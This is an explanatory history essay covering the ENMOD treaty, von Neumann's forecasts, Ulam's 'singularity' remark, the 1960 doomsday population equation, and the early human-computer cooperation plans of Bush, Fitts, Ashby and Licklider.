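Von Neumann predicted "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined", and states have since tried to prohibit them. The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries agreed in July 1974 to discuss the matter and submitted identical drafts a year later, according to a history by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The General Assembly approved the text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, and governments began signing it in May 1977.

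Members of the ENMOD convention promise not to use environmental modification as a weapon against one another. According to the *1976 ENMOD ICRC factsheet* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a member breaks the ban only if it deliberately manipulates natural processes for a hostile purpose and damages another member state. The effects must also be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators defined "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" as months or about a season, and "severe" as serious harm to people, resources or other assets. Their examples of what such techniques might cause include earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in the climate.

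ENMOD prohibits one use of a technology without restricting the technology itself. Members even agree to exchange information about modifying the environment for peaceful purposes. This is a sensible answer to von Neumann's argument about knowledge, since nobody has to decide which part of atmospheric science is harmful. But a state can lawfully develop everything it would need for an attack and break its promise later.

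Nobody knows whether states would keep the promise, because they have never had much to give up. The legal scholar Joanna Jarose (2024) observes in *A Sleeping Giant?* that states did not develop ways to create artificial natural disasters as weapons, and that many lawyers have regarded the convention as a "toothless tiger". She argues that it also covers simpler methods, such as burning or poisoning a landscape on a large scale. In 1992, the members moved towards this view by agreeing that herbicides could fall under the ban.

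Enforcement is weak in the way von Neumann would have expected. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Jarose accepts that this may protect a major power, though she thinks an agreed legal duty would still help other states put diplomatic pressure on it. Only 78 states belong to the convention. Its members have reviewed it twice, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN asked them in 2013 whether they wanted a third review, fewer than ten said yes, according to the ICRC.

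Von Neumann also warned that once climate control became possible, people would exploit it. One small piece of evidence for this is that from 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The armed forces used this crude method as soon as they thought it might work, although nobody could be sure how much rain it added.

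The two treaties provide little evidence about von Neumann's argument from culture, because neither requires anyone to stop inventing. The NPT limits who may own a weapon, and ENMOD limits what states may do to one another. He skipped both kinds of limit when he moved from rejecting prohibition to considering whether people could abolish war.

### "For progress there is no cure"

Von Neumann thought that giving up war would be a much better solution than prohibiting technology, but he did not count on it. He thought the practical reasons for giving up war were stronger than ever, since a new war could be vastly more destructive than the last, but the emotional reasons might fade. The revulsion against war that followed 1918 had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. Fear did not guarantee peace either, since earlier generations had fought despite also believing that war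 had become too destructive.

He wrote that what remained was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or perhaps from year to year. He then said that it was unreasonable to expect a new "cure-all", and followed this with his best-known sentence: "For progress there is no cure." In context, "cure" means a single remedy that would make technology safe once and for all. Two sentences later, he wrote that only relative safety was possible, and that it depended on "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment".

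Without those neighbouring sentences, the line sounds like surrender. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2024), in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, presents von Neumann as a modern Frankenstein and quotes the sentence as evidence that he never considered blocking the road to a merger between people and machines. But the *Fortune* article does not mention such a merger, and von Neumann did consider blocking technology, spending about two pages on why he expected that to fail.

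Von Neumann was close to fatalism about technology. He thought it would continue to accelerate, that appeals for restraint would probably go unheard, and that people would exploit whatever became possible. But he was not a fatalist about survival, which he thought depended on people's decisions. He wrote that it would be necessary "to develop suitable new political forms and procedures", and he would have had no reason to ask for these if he believed that nothing could affect the outcome.

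However, he did not describe the new political forms or explain how anyone would recognise a correct decision at the time. He left this open because he thought experience showed that technological change transforms politics in unpredictable ways and that most first guesses about it are wrong, so a detailed plan drawn up in 1955 would probably have been wrong too. He could name only the human qualities required: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

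Von Neumann's grounds for hope are also weaker than they look. He wrote that the human species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them. But he had begun the article by explaining that, for most of the industrial age, people had come through by expanding into new space, which they could no longer do. If he was right, the earlier successes are weaker evidence about the next test. Also, any species that can look back on its history, even one about to fail its next test, has survived all the earlier ones.

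### The forecasts, in 1980 and now

The energy forecast failed. Nuclear reactors supplied about 11 per cent of American electricity in 1980 and supply a little under a fifth today. Coal, oil and gas still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy. Reactor fuel is cheap, but customers still have to pay for nuclear electricity because reactors are very expensive to build. The mistake was common in von Neumann's circle. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had said in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter".

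Von Neumann was more careful than some of his critics suggest. Morson and Schapiro (2015), in *‘The Fabulous Future’ Asks*, quote him as saying that energy "would be free", but he wrote "may be free". Sarnoff made bolder claims in the same series, and according to Morson and Schapiro he expected nuclear-powered aircraft and cars. They also say that not even von Neumann anticipated the information revolution. They are partly right, since he did not foresee personal computers or anything like the internet. But he did expect computers to take over industrial control and many kinds of planning, which they have done on a large scale.

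Climate control had not arrived by 1980 and still has not. Several countries seed clouds to increase rain or snow, but the effects are modest and hard to measure. No government can steer a hurricane or control its winters. Von Neumann was too optimistic about prediction, which he had named as the main difficulty. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that in a simple model of moving air, tiny initial differences soon lead to completely different outcomes. The real atmosphere behaves similarly, so detailed forecasts become useless after about two weeks. For the same reason, a government that interfered with a storm could not be sure what it had changed.

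Average temperature is easier to predict than weather, and von Neumann's reasoning about it from Krakatoa has lasted better. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by nearly one degree Fahrenheit for a year or two. Some researchers now study whether aircraft could offset global warming by spreading reflective particles at the height the volcano's particles reached. Nobody has tried this on a scale that would affect the climate, but the obstacles are now at least as much political as technical.

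Von Neumann was right to suspect that carbon dioxide was warming the world, but his figure of about one degree Fahrenheit was too high. Modern records suggest that by 1955 the world had warmed by roughly half a degree since the late nineteenth century, and some of that was natural. The total reached about one degree around 1980 and is now about two and a half. Von Neumann wrote only that carbon dioxide "may have" changed the atmosphere enough to account for a one-degree warming, though Ellenberg credits him with describing a world already a degree warmer because of fossil fuels. He mentioned the warming as evidence that people could alter the climate, in a passage about doing so deliberately. He did not predict that the warming would continue, and he expected nuclear power to replace coal and oil within a few decades.

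Warming is nevertheless the best support for his general account. Every country that burns coal changes the climate of all the others, and no country can move away from the effects. He missed that people would change the climate worldwide as a side effect of an old technology, while the deliberate methods he described went almost unused.

Von Neumann wrote that the tensions of 1955 would have led to war in any recent century, but that it would be "presumptuous" to say firmly whether they would do so by 1980. His published view was more cautious than the gloomy one Ulam remembered. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962 but never fought each other openly, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Von Neumann did expect the crisis to grow far beyond earlier patterns by 1980. Measured by the number of weapons, it did, as the world's stock of nuclear warheads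 rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1955 to more than 50,000.

The absence of nuclear war since 1955 does not prove that von Neumann exaggerated the danger. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since then, the chance of getting through all 71 years without one would be 0.99<sup>71</sup>, or about 49 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would be below 3 per cent. The peace is therefore good evidence that a calamity was not almost certain to come soon, but it would be unsurprising if the risk had been 1 per cent a year.

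## The "singularity" remark of 1958 and the doomsday equation of 1960

Von Neumann wrote in *Fortune* that technology was still accelerating, but he did not say where the acceleration would end. The phrase people now quote as his answer comes from Ulam's 1958 memorial article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, published the year after von Neumann's death. Ulam wrote that one conversation "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. These seemed to be bringing humanity close to "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

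Ulam devoted one sentence to the conversation and did not date it, though it must have taken place before February 1957. He used quotation marks for von Neumann's words in the preceding sentence but none in this one, so the wording may be von Neumann's, Ulam's or a mixture, and either man may have chosen the word "singularity".

In the quoted remark, von Neumann worried that people might come to value abstract research less, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Ulam did not say whether this remark came from the same conversation as the one about a "singularity". If it did, the break von Neumann had in mind may have been partly a change in what people care about. Neither sentence mentions computers or machines more intelligent than people.

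An earlier draft survives in the correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Ulam sent it to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, on 30 December 1957, saying he had written it in haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam revised some of the surrounding text before publication but left the singularity sentence as it was. The draft therefore shows that Ulam was content with his wording, but it does not help recover von Neumann's original words.

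Later writers have often removed the uncertainty. Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that a *Forbes* article presented the sentence as a 1958 statement by von Neumann, who was already dead by then. The article also left out the opening words about a conversation, which turned a friend's recollection into a direct assertion.

On the next page, Ulam suspected that von Neumann had wrongly feared a calamity soon after the war because he took too rational a view of historical events. Ulam thought this was possibly because his friend relied too heavily on game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation that von Neumann had largely founded. Ulam evidently did not consider him reliable at predicting upheaval.

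### Growth that becomes infinite

"Ever accelerating" progress can follow two very different curves. In exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year. At 1 per cent a year, it doubles about every 70 years. The yearly gain keeps growing, but the total is finite on any given date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger. A simple equation covers both cases:

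dx/dt = a·x<sup>1+b</sup>

Here x is the quantity, t is time, and a and b are constants, with a above zero. If b is zero, this is exponential growth. If b is above zero, dividing both sides by x<sup>1+b</sup> and integrating gives

x<sup>−b</sup> = x<sub>0</sub><sup>−b</sup> − a·b·t

where x<sub>0</sub> is the starting value. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·b·x<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup>). At that moment x is infinite.

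Suppose x starts at 1, with a = 0.01 per year and b = 1. The singularity then comes after 1/(0.01 × 1 × 1), or 100 years, and the solution is x = 100/(100 − t). The quantity reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the century. With exponential growth at a constant 1 per cent a year, x would reach only 2.7 after 100 years. A smaller b delays the singularity, so with b = 0.1 it comes after 1,000 years.

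The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. After twenty years, the hyperbolic one is at 1.25 and the exponential one at 1.22, a difference that a modest error in the data could hide. Either curve can therefore fit a short or rough record of past growth, but they give completely different forecasts.

No population or stock of machines can become infinite, so a growth formula with a singularity at a given date must fail by that date. No one can work out from the mathematics alone what will happen instead.

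### What "essential singularity" may have meant

Ulam's phrase has a technical meaning in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, and that meaning differs from the blow-up of a hyperbola. A complex number combines an ordinary number with a multiple of the square root of −1. Complex numbers correspond to points on a plane, so a variable can approach a given point from any direction.

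The function 1/z has a singularity at z = 0 called a pole, where the function's size grows without limit as z approaches zero from any direction. A pole is a fairly mild kind of singularity, because multiplying 1/z by z removes it. The hyperbola 100/(100 − t) has a pole at t = 100.

The function e<sup>1/z</sup> has an essential singularity at zero, and its behaviour there depends on the direction from which z approaches. The function grows without limit as z approaches through positive numbers, and is about 22,000 at z = 0.1. It shrinks towards zero as z approaches through negative numbers, and is about 0.00005 at z = −0.1. Along the line of purely imaginary numbers, its size stays at exactly 1 while its value circles faster and faster. Multiplying the function by z any number of times does not remove the singularity. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any region around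 an essential singularity, however small, a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

If Ulam meant the phrase strictly, he was describing a point near which history could be heading almost anywhere, so that past trends would be no guide to what came after, rather than infinite progress. A remark on the next page supports this reading. Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation", the term in complex analysis for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. No such extension can pass straight through an essential singularity.

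But "essential" is also an ordinary word for "fundamental", and Ulam may have only wanted a striking image that the *Bulletin*'s readers, who were mathematicians, would enjoy. In the next paragraph he described von Neumann's habit of commenting on history, often ironically, "with a mathematician's formulation", and the remark could have been one of those comments.

The reference to accelerating progress fits the hyperbola better, since ever-faster improvement might seem to lead to infinity, but exponential growth also accelerates without producing a singularity. Von Neumann estimated that computing capacity had nearly doubled every year, which is exponential growth. Ulam's sentence gives no date and is poor evidence that von Neumann expected technology to follow a hyperbolic curve.

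### The doomsday equation

Two years later, three researchers at the University of Illinois published a hyperbolic curve of world population with a date attached. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist born in Vienna in 1911, was a leading figure in cybernetics, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. In *Doomsday* (1960), a paper in *Science*, the three set out to show what would happen if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

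They started from the usual model, in which a growing population gets in its own way. More fruit flies in a bottle means more competition for food, so growth per fly falls and the total levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition would amount to humanity playing a "two-person game with nature as its opponent", and more people might then play it better. The authors therefore let growth per person rise with the population N:

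growth per person = a<sub>0</sub>·N<sup>1/k</sup>

This is the equation from the example above, with b equal to 1/k. Its solution is N = K/(t<sub>0</sub> − t)<sup>k</sup>, where t<sub>0</sub> is the date when N becomes infinite. The authors called that date "doomsday".

To find the three constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that came closest to them. (They left 1958 itself out of the calculation.) The result was

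N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup>/(2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Since k is almost exactly 1, the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population.

For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The true figure was about 3.0 billion. For 2020, the time left is 6.87 years, and the same steps give 26.6 billion people, more than three times the true figure of about 7.9 billion.

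| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

Under the formula, the population always doubles in about half the time left before doomsday. As of 1960, the next doubling would take 34 years. The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.503. It also predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." One day before doomsday there would be 62 trillion people, each with about 24 square feet of land.

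The exact day was partly a joke. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November and, allowing for rounding, could mean any day from the 12th to the 16th. But the calculation had an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, which gave a range from 2021 to 2032. According to a *New York Times* report from the time, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the middle of that range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

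Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that the method would have worked in the past. They wrote that Charlemagne, using the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and that Elizabeth I and Napoleon, using the evidence in theirs, could have predicted it to within 110 and 30. They also enjoyed running the curve backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

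The fit to the distant past is weaker than the paper suggests. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, while modern estimates mostly lie between 170 and 300 million. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko repeated the exercise with figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was at first exponential, with the population doubling about every 2,000 years, and became hyperbolic only from around 1700. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev similarly finds that the formula fits well between 1600 and about 1950. Three or four centuries is still a long time for such a simple formula to work, but it is much less than two millennia.

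### The replies, and thirty years of apparent success

In March 1961, *Science* published eleven pages of debate, including letters by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (*Doomsday*, 1961) and a response from the three authors. Mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The authors defended their mathematics and conclusions. They replied again in April 1962 with a paper whose title, as Umpleby lists it, contrasted "projections" with "forecasts". A projection is a calculation of what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast is a claim that it will continue. The 1960 paper had the word "if" in its subtitle but not in its main title.

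One objection was that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. This is correct, but the formula breaks that limit only in May 2025, when it already gives 120 billion people. The birth rate in 1960 gave a tighter limit. About 35 babies were born that year for every thousand people, so even if nobody had died, the population could have grown by only 3.5 per cent a year. The formula's growth rate passes 3.5 per cent in 1998. To stay on the curve after that, the population would have needed a birth rate higher than in 1960 and rising every year.

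In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But for the next three decades the world's population was larger than the formula predicted, and in 1987 Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast's date. It dropped below the formula's figure at about that time and has fallen further behind ever since.

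This success was misleading, because the trend had turned long before. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026). The formula gave a rate of only 1.6 per cent for that year, but its rate kept rising, and the two met in the mid-1970s. The formula's total still looked right for another twenty years, because the actual population had risen above it and slowing growth took that long to close the gap. Checking the growth rate instead could have revealed the problem by 1980.

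### Why growth slowed

Von Foerster and his colleagues had attributed the acceleration to cooperation, which has no obvious upper limit. The immediate cause of much of the recent growth was that fewer people were dying, especially children, as the demographer Dean Spears explains in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). Cooperation helped produce the medicine and food that saved these lives, but a death rate can fall only so far, and the extra growth runs out as the rate approaches its floor.

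Families also began to have fewer children. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility, as Gibbs reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). That is true of the equation but hardly fair to the paper, whose last section is almost entirely about reducing births. Von Foerster and his co-authors called for a "peoplo-stat", a feedback mechanism that would regulate population as a thermostat regulates temperature. They calculated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family, and mentioned heavier taxes on larger families as one suggestion.

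The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to MacEachern. The change the authors thought would be extraordinarily difficult to arrange has therefore largely happened, mostly without a central controller. Contraception, schooling and paid work for women, and the move to cities contributed. But some governments used force. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, whose argument Asharq Al-Awsat summarised in *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), cites forced sterilisation in South Asia and China's one-child policy among the harms done in the name of preventing overpopulation.

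The population has kept growing despite the halving because people live longer and many young adults are having children. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* cites the United Nations projection that the population will peak at roughly 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and be slightly lower by 2100.

### November 2026

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, according to KOSMO's *Freitag, der 13* (2026). Most of what journalists and scientists wrote for the occasion treated the paper as a lesson in forecasting. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* that October, called it a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". He faulted it for treating a temporary demographic change as a timeless law, not for its mathematics.

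Woolhouse was harsher. He argued that the way anyone builds a model limits the results it can produce, and that von Foerster had chosen his equation to guarantee a catastrophe. This criticism has some merit. Once the authors had assumed that growth per person rises with the population, a singularity was certain, and the data determined only its date. But that date could have been thousands of years away, and the estimates for recent centuries did show the population doubling in less and less time.

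Alexander (2019) connects the equation with technology in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. The essay treats population and technology as a loop in which more people produce more inventions, which in turn support more people. Alexander argues that the loop broke when being able to feed more children no longer led families to have them, and that AI might restart it by letting money buy researchers directly. The 1960 paper contains the argument about the loop but not the one about AI, since its equation does not include machines.

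In Vienna, researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference", where they discussed superintelligent computers alongside nuclear weapons and antibiotic resistance. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) discussed von Foerster's singularity alongside the AI singularity, and stated that experts had warned of the AI one since the 1960s. Good warned in the 1960s about machines that could design better machines, but he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made "singularity" a common name for it.

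## Licklider and other plans for cooperation, 1945–1962

Von Foerster and his students explained population growth by people's ability to cooperate. In March 1960, eight months before their paper appeared, Licklider published a plan for cooperation between people and computers. He called this cooperation man-computer symbiosis and did not expect it to last forever. Bush, Fitts and Ashby had already worked on parts of the same problem.

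### A desk, a list and an amplifier

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, ran the American government's wartime research office. In *As We May Think*, an article for the *Atlantic Monthly*, Bush (1945) complained that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could find again. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity had been lost for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to use it. Bush put much of the blame on indexes, which usually give each item a single place, so a reader who has found one item has to start again for the next. Human memory moves directly from one item to another by association.

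Bush therefore imagined the "memex", a desk that held its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm and projected them onto screens. He assumed film that could shrink a page a hundredfold in each direction, or 10,000 times in area, compared with 400 times in 1945. A million volumes would then fit into one end of the desk. The owner could call up a book by typing its code, but Bush cared most about linking items. When the owner displayed two pages and tapped a key, the machine would mark each page with dots that recorded the other's number. Pressing a button while viewing either page would then bring up the other.

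Bush called a chain of these links a "trail". He described a man who wonders why the short Turkish bow apparently outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades. The man links an encyclopedia article to a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity and adds a page of his own. Years later he copies the whole trail for a friend, who puts it into his own memex.

Nobody built the desk Bush described, though links between web pages do a similar job. Bush thought a machine could help whenever thought "runs along an accepted groove" but could not replace mature, creative thought. Wiener soon made much the same distinction, but he worried about the people who earned their living from routine work, while Bush was writing for scientists, who would be glad to be rid of it.

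A line between creative and repetitive thought is not much help to someone designing a control room. In 1951 ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the American board that was planning a new air traffic control system. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, went through the relevant abilities and asked whether people or machines had more of each. Their summary became known as the Fitts list, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all eleven entries. In shortened form, they are:

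| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
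| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Fitts and his colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Many readers ignored the warning and treated the list as permanent. By 2026 it was at best doubtful that people still outperformed machines at several of the listed human strengths, such as perceiving patterns.

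Critics have also objected that the list leaves out motivation, fatigue and jobs that people and machines both do well or both do badly. Some reject the whole method, because handing a task to a machine also changes the work that people still have to do. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of what organisations automate, in which they give a job to a machine if it does the job better than a person. This plausibly describes how employers behave, but it does not show that the result will be safe.

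Fitts and his colleagues saw this danger themselves. They thought automatic control with a person watching in case it failed was one of the worst ways to keep anybody alert. People who watch a machine for hours get bored, and someone who has not been following the traffic cannot suddenly take charge of it. They therefore recommended that machines generally monitor people, for instance by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The chairman of the committee that submitted the report expected disagreement about whether people were such poor monitors, and he wanted experiments to settle it.

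Bush and Fitts left the most difficult thinking to people. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted machines to solve problems that were too hard for anyone. Ashby (1956), in an essay reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, started from the steam engine. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but he may control a thousand, which is 10,000 times as much. An "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio would turn an average IQ of 100 into one of a million. That figure means very little, because an IQ score shows how someone compares with other people. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* explained the idea with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscles.

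Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. The difficulty is in the selecting, because a long enough random sequence will contain every answer. But a small selection can set off a larger one. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green. Choosing between the two is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 numbers, which takes log<sub>2</sub> 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

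In the same way, people could tell a machine what kind of society they wanted and leave it to find one. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would reject one arrangement after another until it reached a stable one that met these conditions.

A search through a thousand settings, each with a hundred possible values, would have to cover 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, more than any computer could try. But if the machine can get each setting right separately, it needs only 1,000 × 100 trials, which take about 28 hours at one a second. Ashby thought that social and economic problems could often be divided, at least partly, into parts that can be solved separately. He also suggested searching in a model, which is faster than experimenting on the real system.

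Ashby's plan leaves people little to do once they have stated the conditions, which is a weakness because people rarely think of everything they want beforehand. A government could meet all three of his conditions by putting the unemployed in labour camps and paying their families £500. Wiener had used the monkey's paw story to make the same point about wishes. Someone who saw the camps in the machine's first proposal could reject it and add another condition, but this requires a person and a machine to take turns. Licklider wanted computers that would let people work this way.

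### How Licklider spent his working day

Licklider looked for a study of how scientists and engineers divide their working time but found nothing comparable to the time-and-motion studies of factory work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record how he spent his own. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as they were finished. He also compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours calculating comparable results and then a few seconds learning what he needed from them.

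Licklider also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by whether he could manage the clerical work rather than whether he was clever enough to solve them. If other researchers did the same, science lost more than the hours spent on clerical work, because some problems were never attempted.

The 85 per cent figure is weak evidence about anyone else. Licklider was the only subject, and he also judged which activities counted as thinking. He did not say how many hours he recorded. He soon found that his main activity was keeping records, so he recorded less detail than he had planned. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, and said he hoped his habits were untypical but feared they were not.

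Even if the figure is right, the possible gain depends on how much of the preparation a computer can take over. If it did all of it instantly, Licklider would need only 15 per cent of the time for the same thinking and work nearly seven times as fast. If it did half, he would need 57.5 per cent of the time and work only 1.7 times as fast. Some of the preparation may also have been useful. A scientist who spends an afternoon reconciling six experiments learns how each was done, and might distrust one of them as a result.

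### Partners, tools and leftovers

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two different kinds of organism living closely together, often to the benefit of both. His example was a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the fig, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing relationships between people and machines. In the older one, which the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplies the purpose and direction, and the machine extends an arm or an eye, as a crane does for its driver. Licklider did not count this as symbiosis because only the person thinks.

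The other relationship had appeared with automation. Engineers set out to build a fully automatic system, found functions they could not automate, and employed people to perform them. Licklider wrote that such people "are there more to help than to be helped". He called these systems "semi-automatic" and thought they had fallen short of their goal.

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was an American air-defence network and the largest computer system of its day. Licklider had worked on the human side of it at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Radar stations sent aircraft positions over telephone lines to a computer, which combined them into tracks and drew these on screens. An operator could request information about a track by pointing a light-sensitive gun at it. The computer then worked out how a fighter could intercept the aircraft, while officers decided whether to send one. The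 first centre began operating in 1958, and the Air Force eventually had more than twenty.

Licklider's criticism of semi-automatic systems fits SAGE, although he did not name it there. Later in the paper he mentioned SAGE with more approval, as a system in which the computer already suggested courses of action. SAGE operators were closer to partnership with the computer than most computer users were, because they saw results on a screen within seconds and could respond to them instead of waiting for a batch to run. But the designers had fixed in advance what the operators could ask, and nobody could use SAGE to explore a new problem.

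### Directing a battle by batch processing

Licklider asked his readers to imagine directing a battle with an ordinary computer. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program, which means translating it into machine instructions, and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The commander gets twenty feet of paper covered in numbers, which give him only a tactic to explore with another simulation, and by then the battle is over.

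The computer has worked for 347 seconds. If "next week" means seven days after the user began, that is about one part in 1,700 of his wait, so a computer a thousand times faster would save him less than six minutes. The delay came from the way people had to use the machine. Elsewhere in the paper, Licklider warned that a commander could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. The assembly and the calculation would fit into that time, and so would five more calculations if each needed only new numbers.

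The same delay ruled out trial and error in peacetime. A computer of 1960 could choose between alternatives, but the programmer had to foresee them all. This did not matter to a user who already understood the problem, but Licklider was more interested in problems that people begin to understand only after trying something and seeing it fail. A scientist who needs twenty attempts to find the right question will finish in an afternoon if each takes ten minutes. If each takes a week, the work will take five months, and most people would give up or choose an easier question.

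### Who would do what

Licklider's division of work resembles the Fitts list. People would set the goals, ask the questions, suggest hypotheses and models, and judge the results. They would also remember, for example, that somebody had done relevant work in about 1947, and roughly where it might have appeared. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model that could be tested against data. It would run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. It would also make simple evaluations of proposed actions when there was enough information for a formal statistical analysis. Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising patterns.

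People would also handle very unlikely situations that nobody had written a program for. Licklider pointed out that although each of these is rare, the chance that at least one will occur is much higher. Suppose a system has a thousand possible emergencies, all independent, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day. The chance that at least one happens that day is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or nearly 10 per cent.

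Unlike Fitts and his colleagues, Licklider expected the contributions of the person and the computer to mix until it was hard to tell them apart. Each might supply a useful precedent, and the computer might then propose what the person already had in mind. This would make the partnership better at thinking, but it would also make responsibility for a mistake harder to trace, a problem Licklider did not discuss.

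Licklider's most quoted statement about the division of work is that people will set the goals. He stated this without qualification in the paper's opening summary, but in the main text he wrote that people would do so, "of course, at least in the early years". He did not say who would set the goals later, or how people would notice that the early years were over. The paper therefore does not support the view that people will always be in charge of the partnership, though the summary alone suggests it.

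### What the partnership needed

Licklider admitted that neither the equipment nor the programs existed yet. One obstacle was that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Renting a UNIVAC worked out to about $94 an hour, roughly forty times what an American factory worker earned per hour in 1960. Licklider treated the difference in speed between computer and person as a matter of cost, whereas Wiener, writing in the same year, regarded it as a danger.

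The remedy was time-sharing, in which the computer runs one user's program for a fraction of a second, stores its place, and moves on to the next user's. Suppose thirty people share a machine and each gets a fifth of a second. If all of them want it at once, each gets a turn every six seconds. Usually most of them are reading, typing or thinking, so the wait is much shorter. Each pays about $3 an hour and can use the computer almost as if it were their own. Licklider imagined that in ten or fifteen years "thinking centers" would combine such a computer with the functions of a library, and that communication lines would connect them to one another and to individual users.

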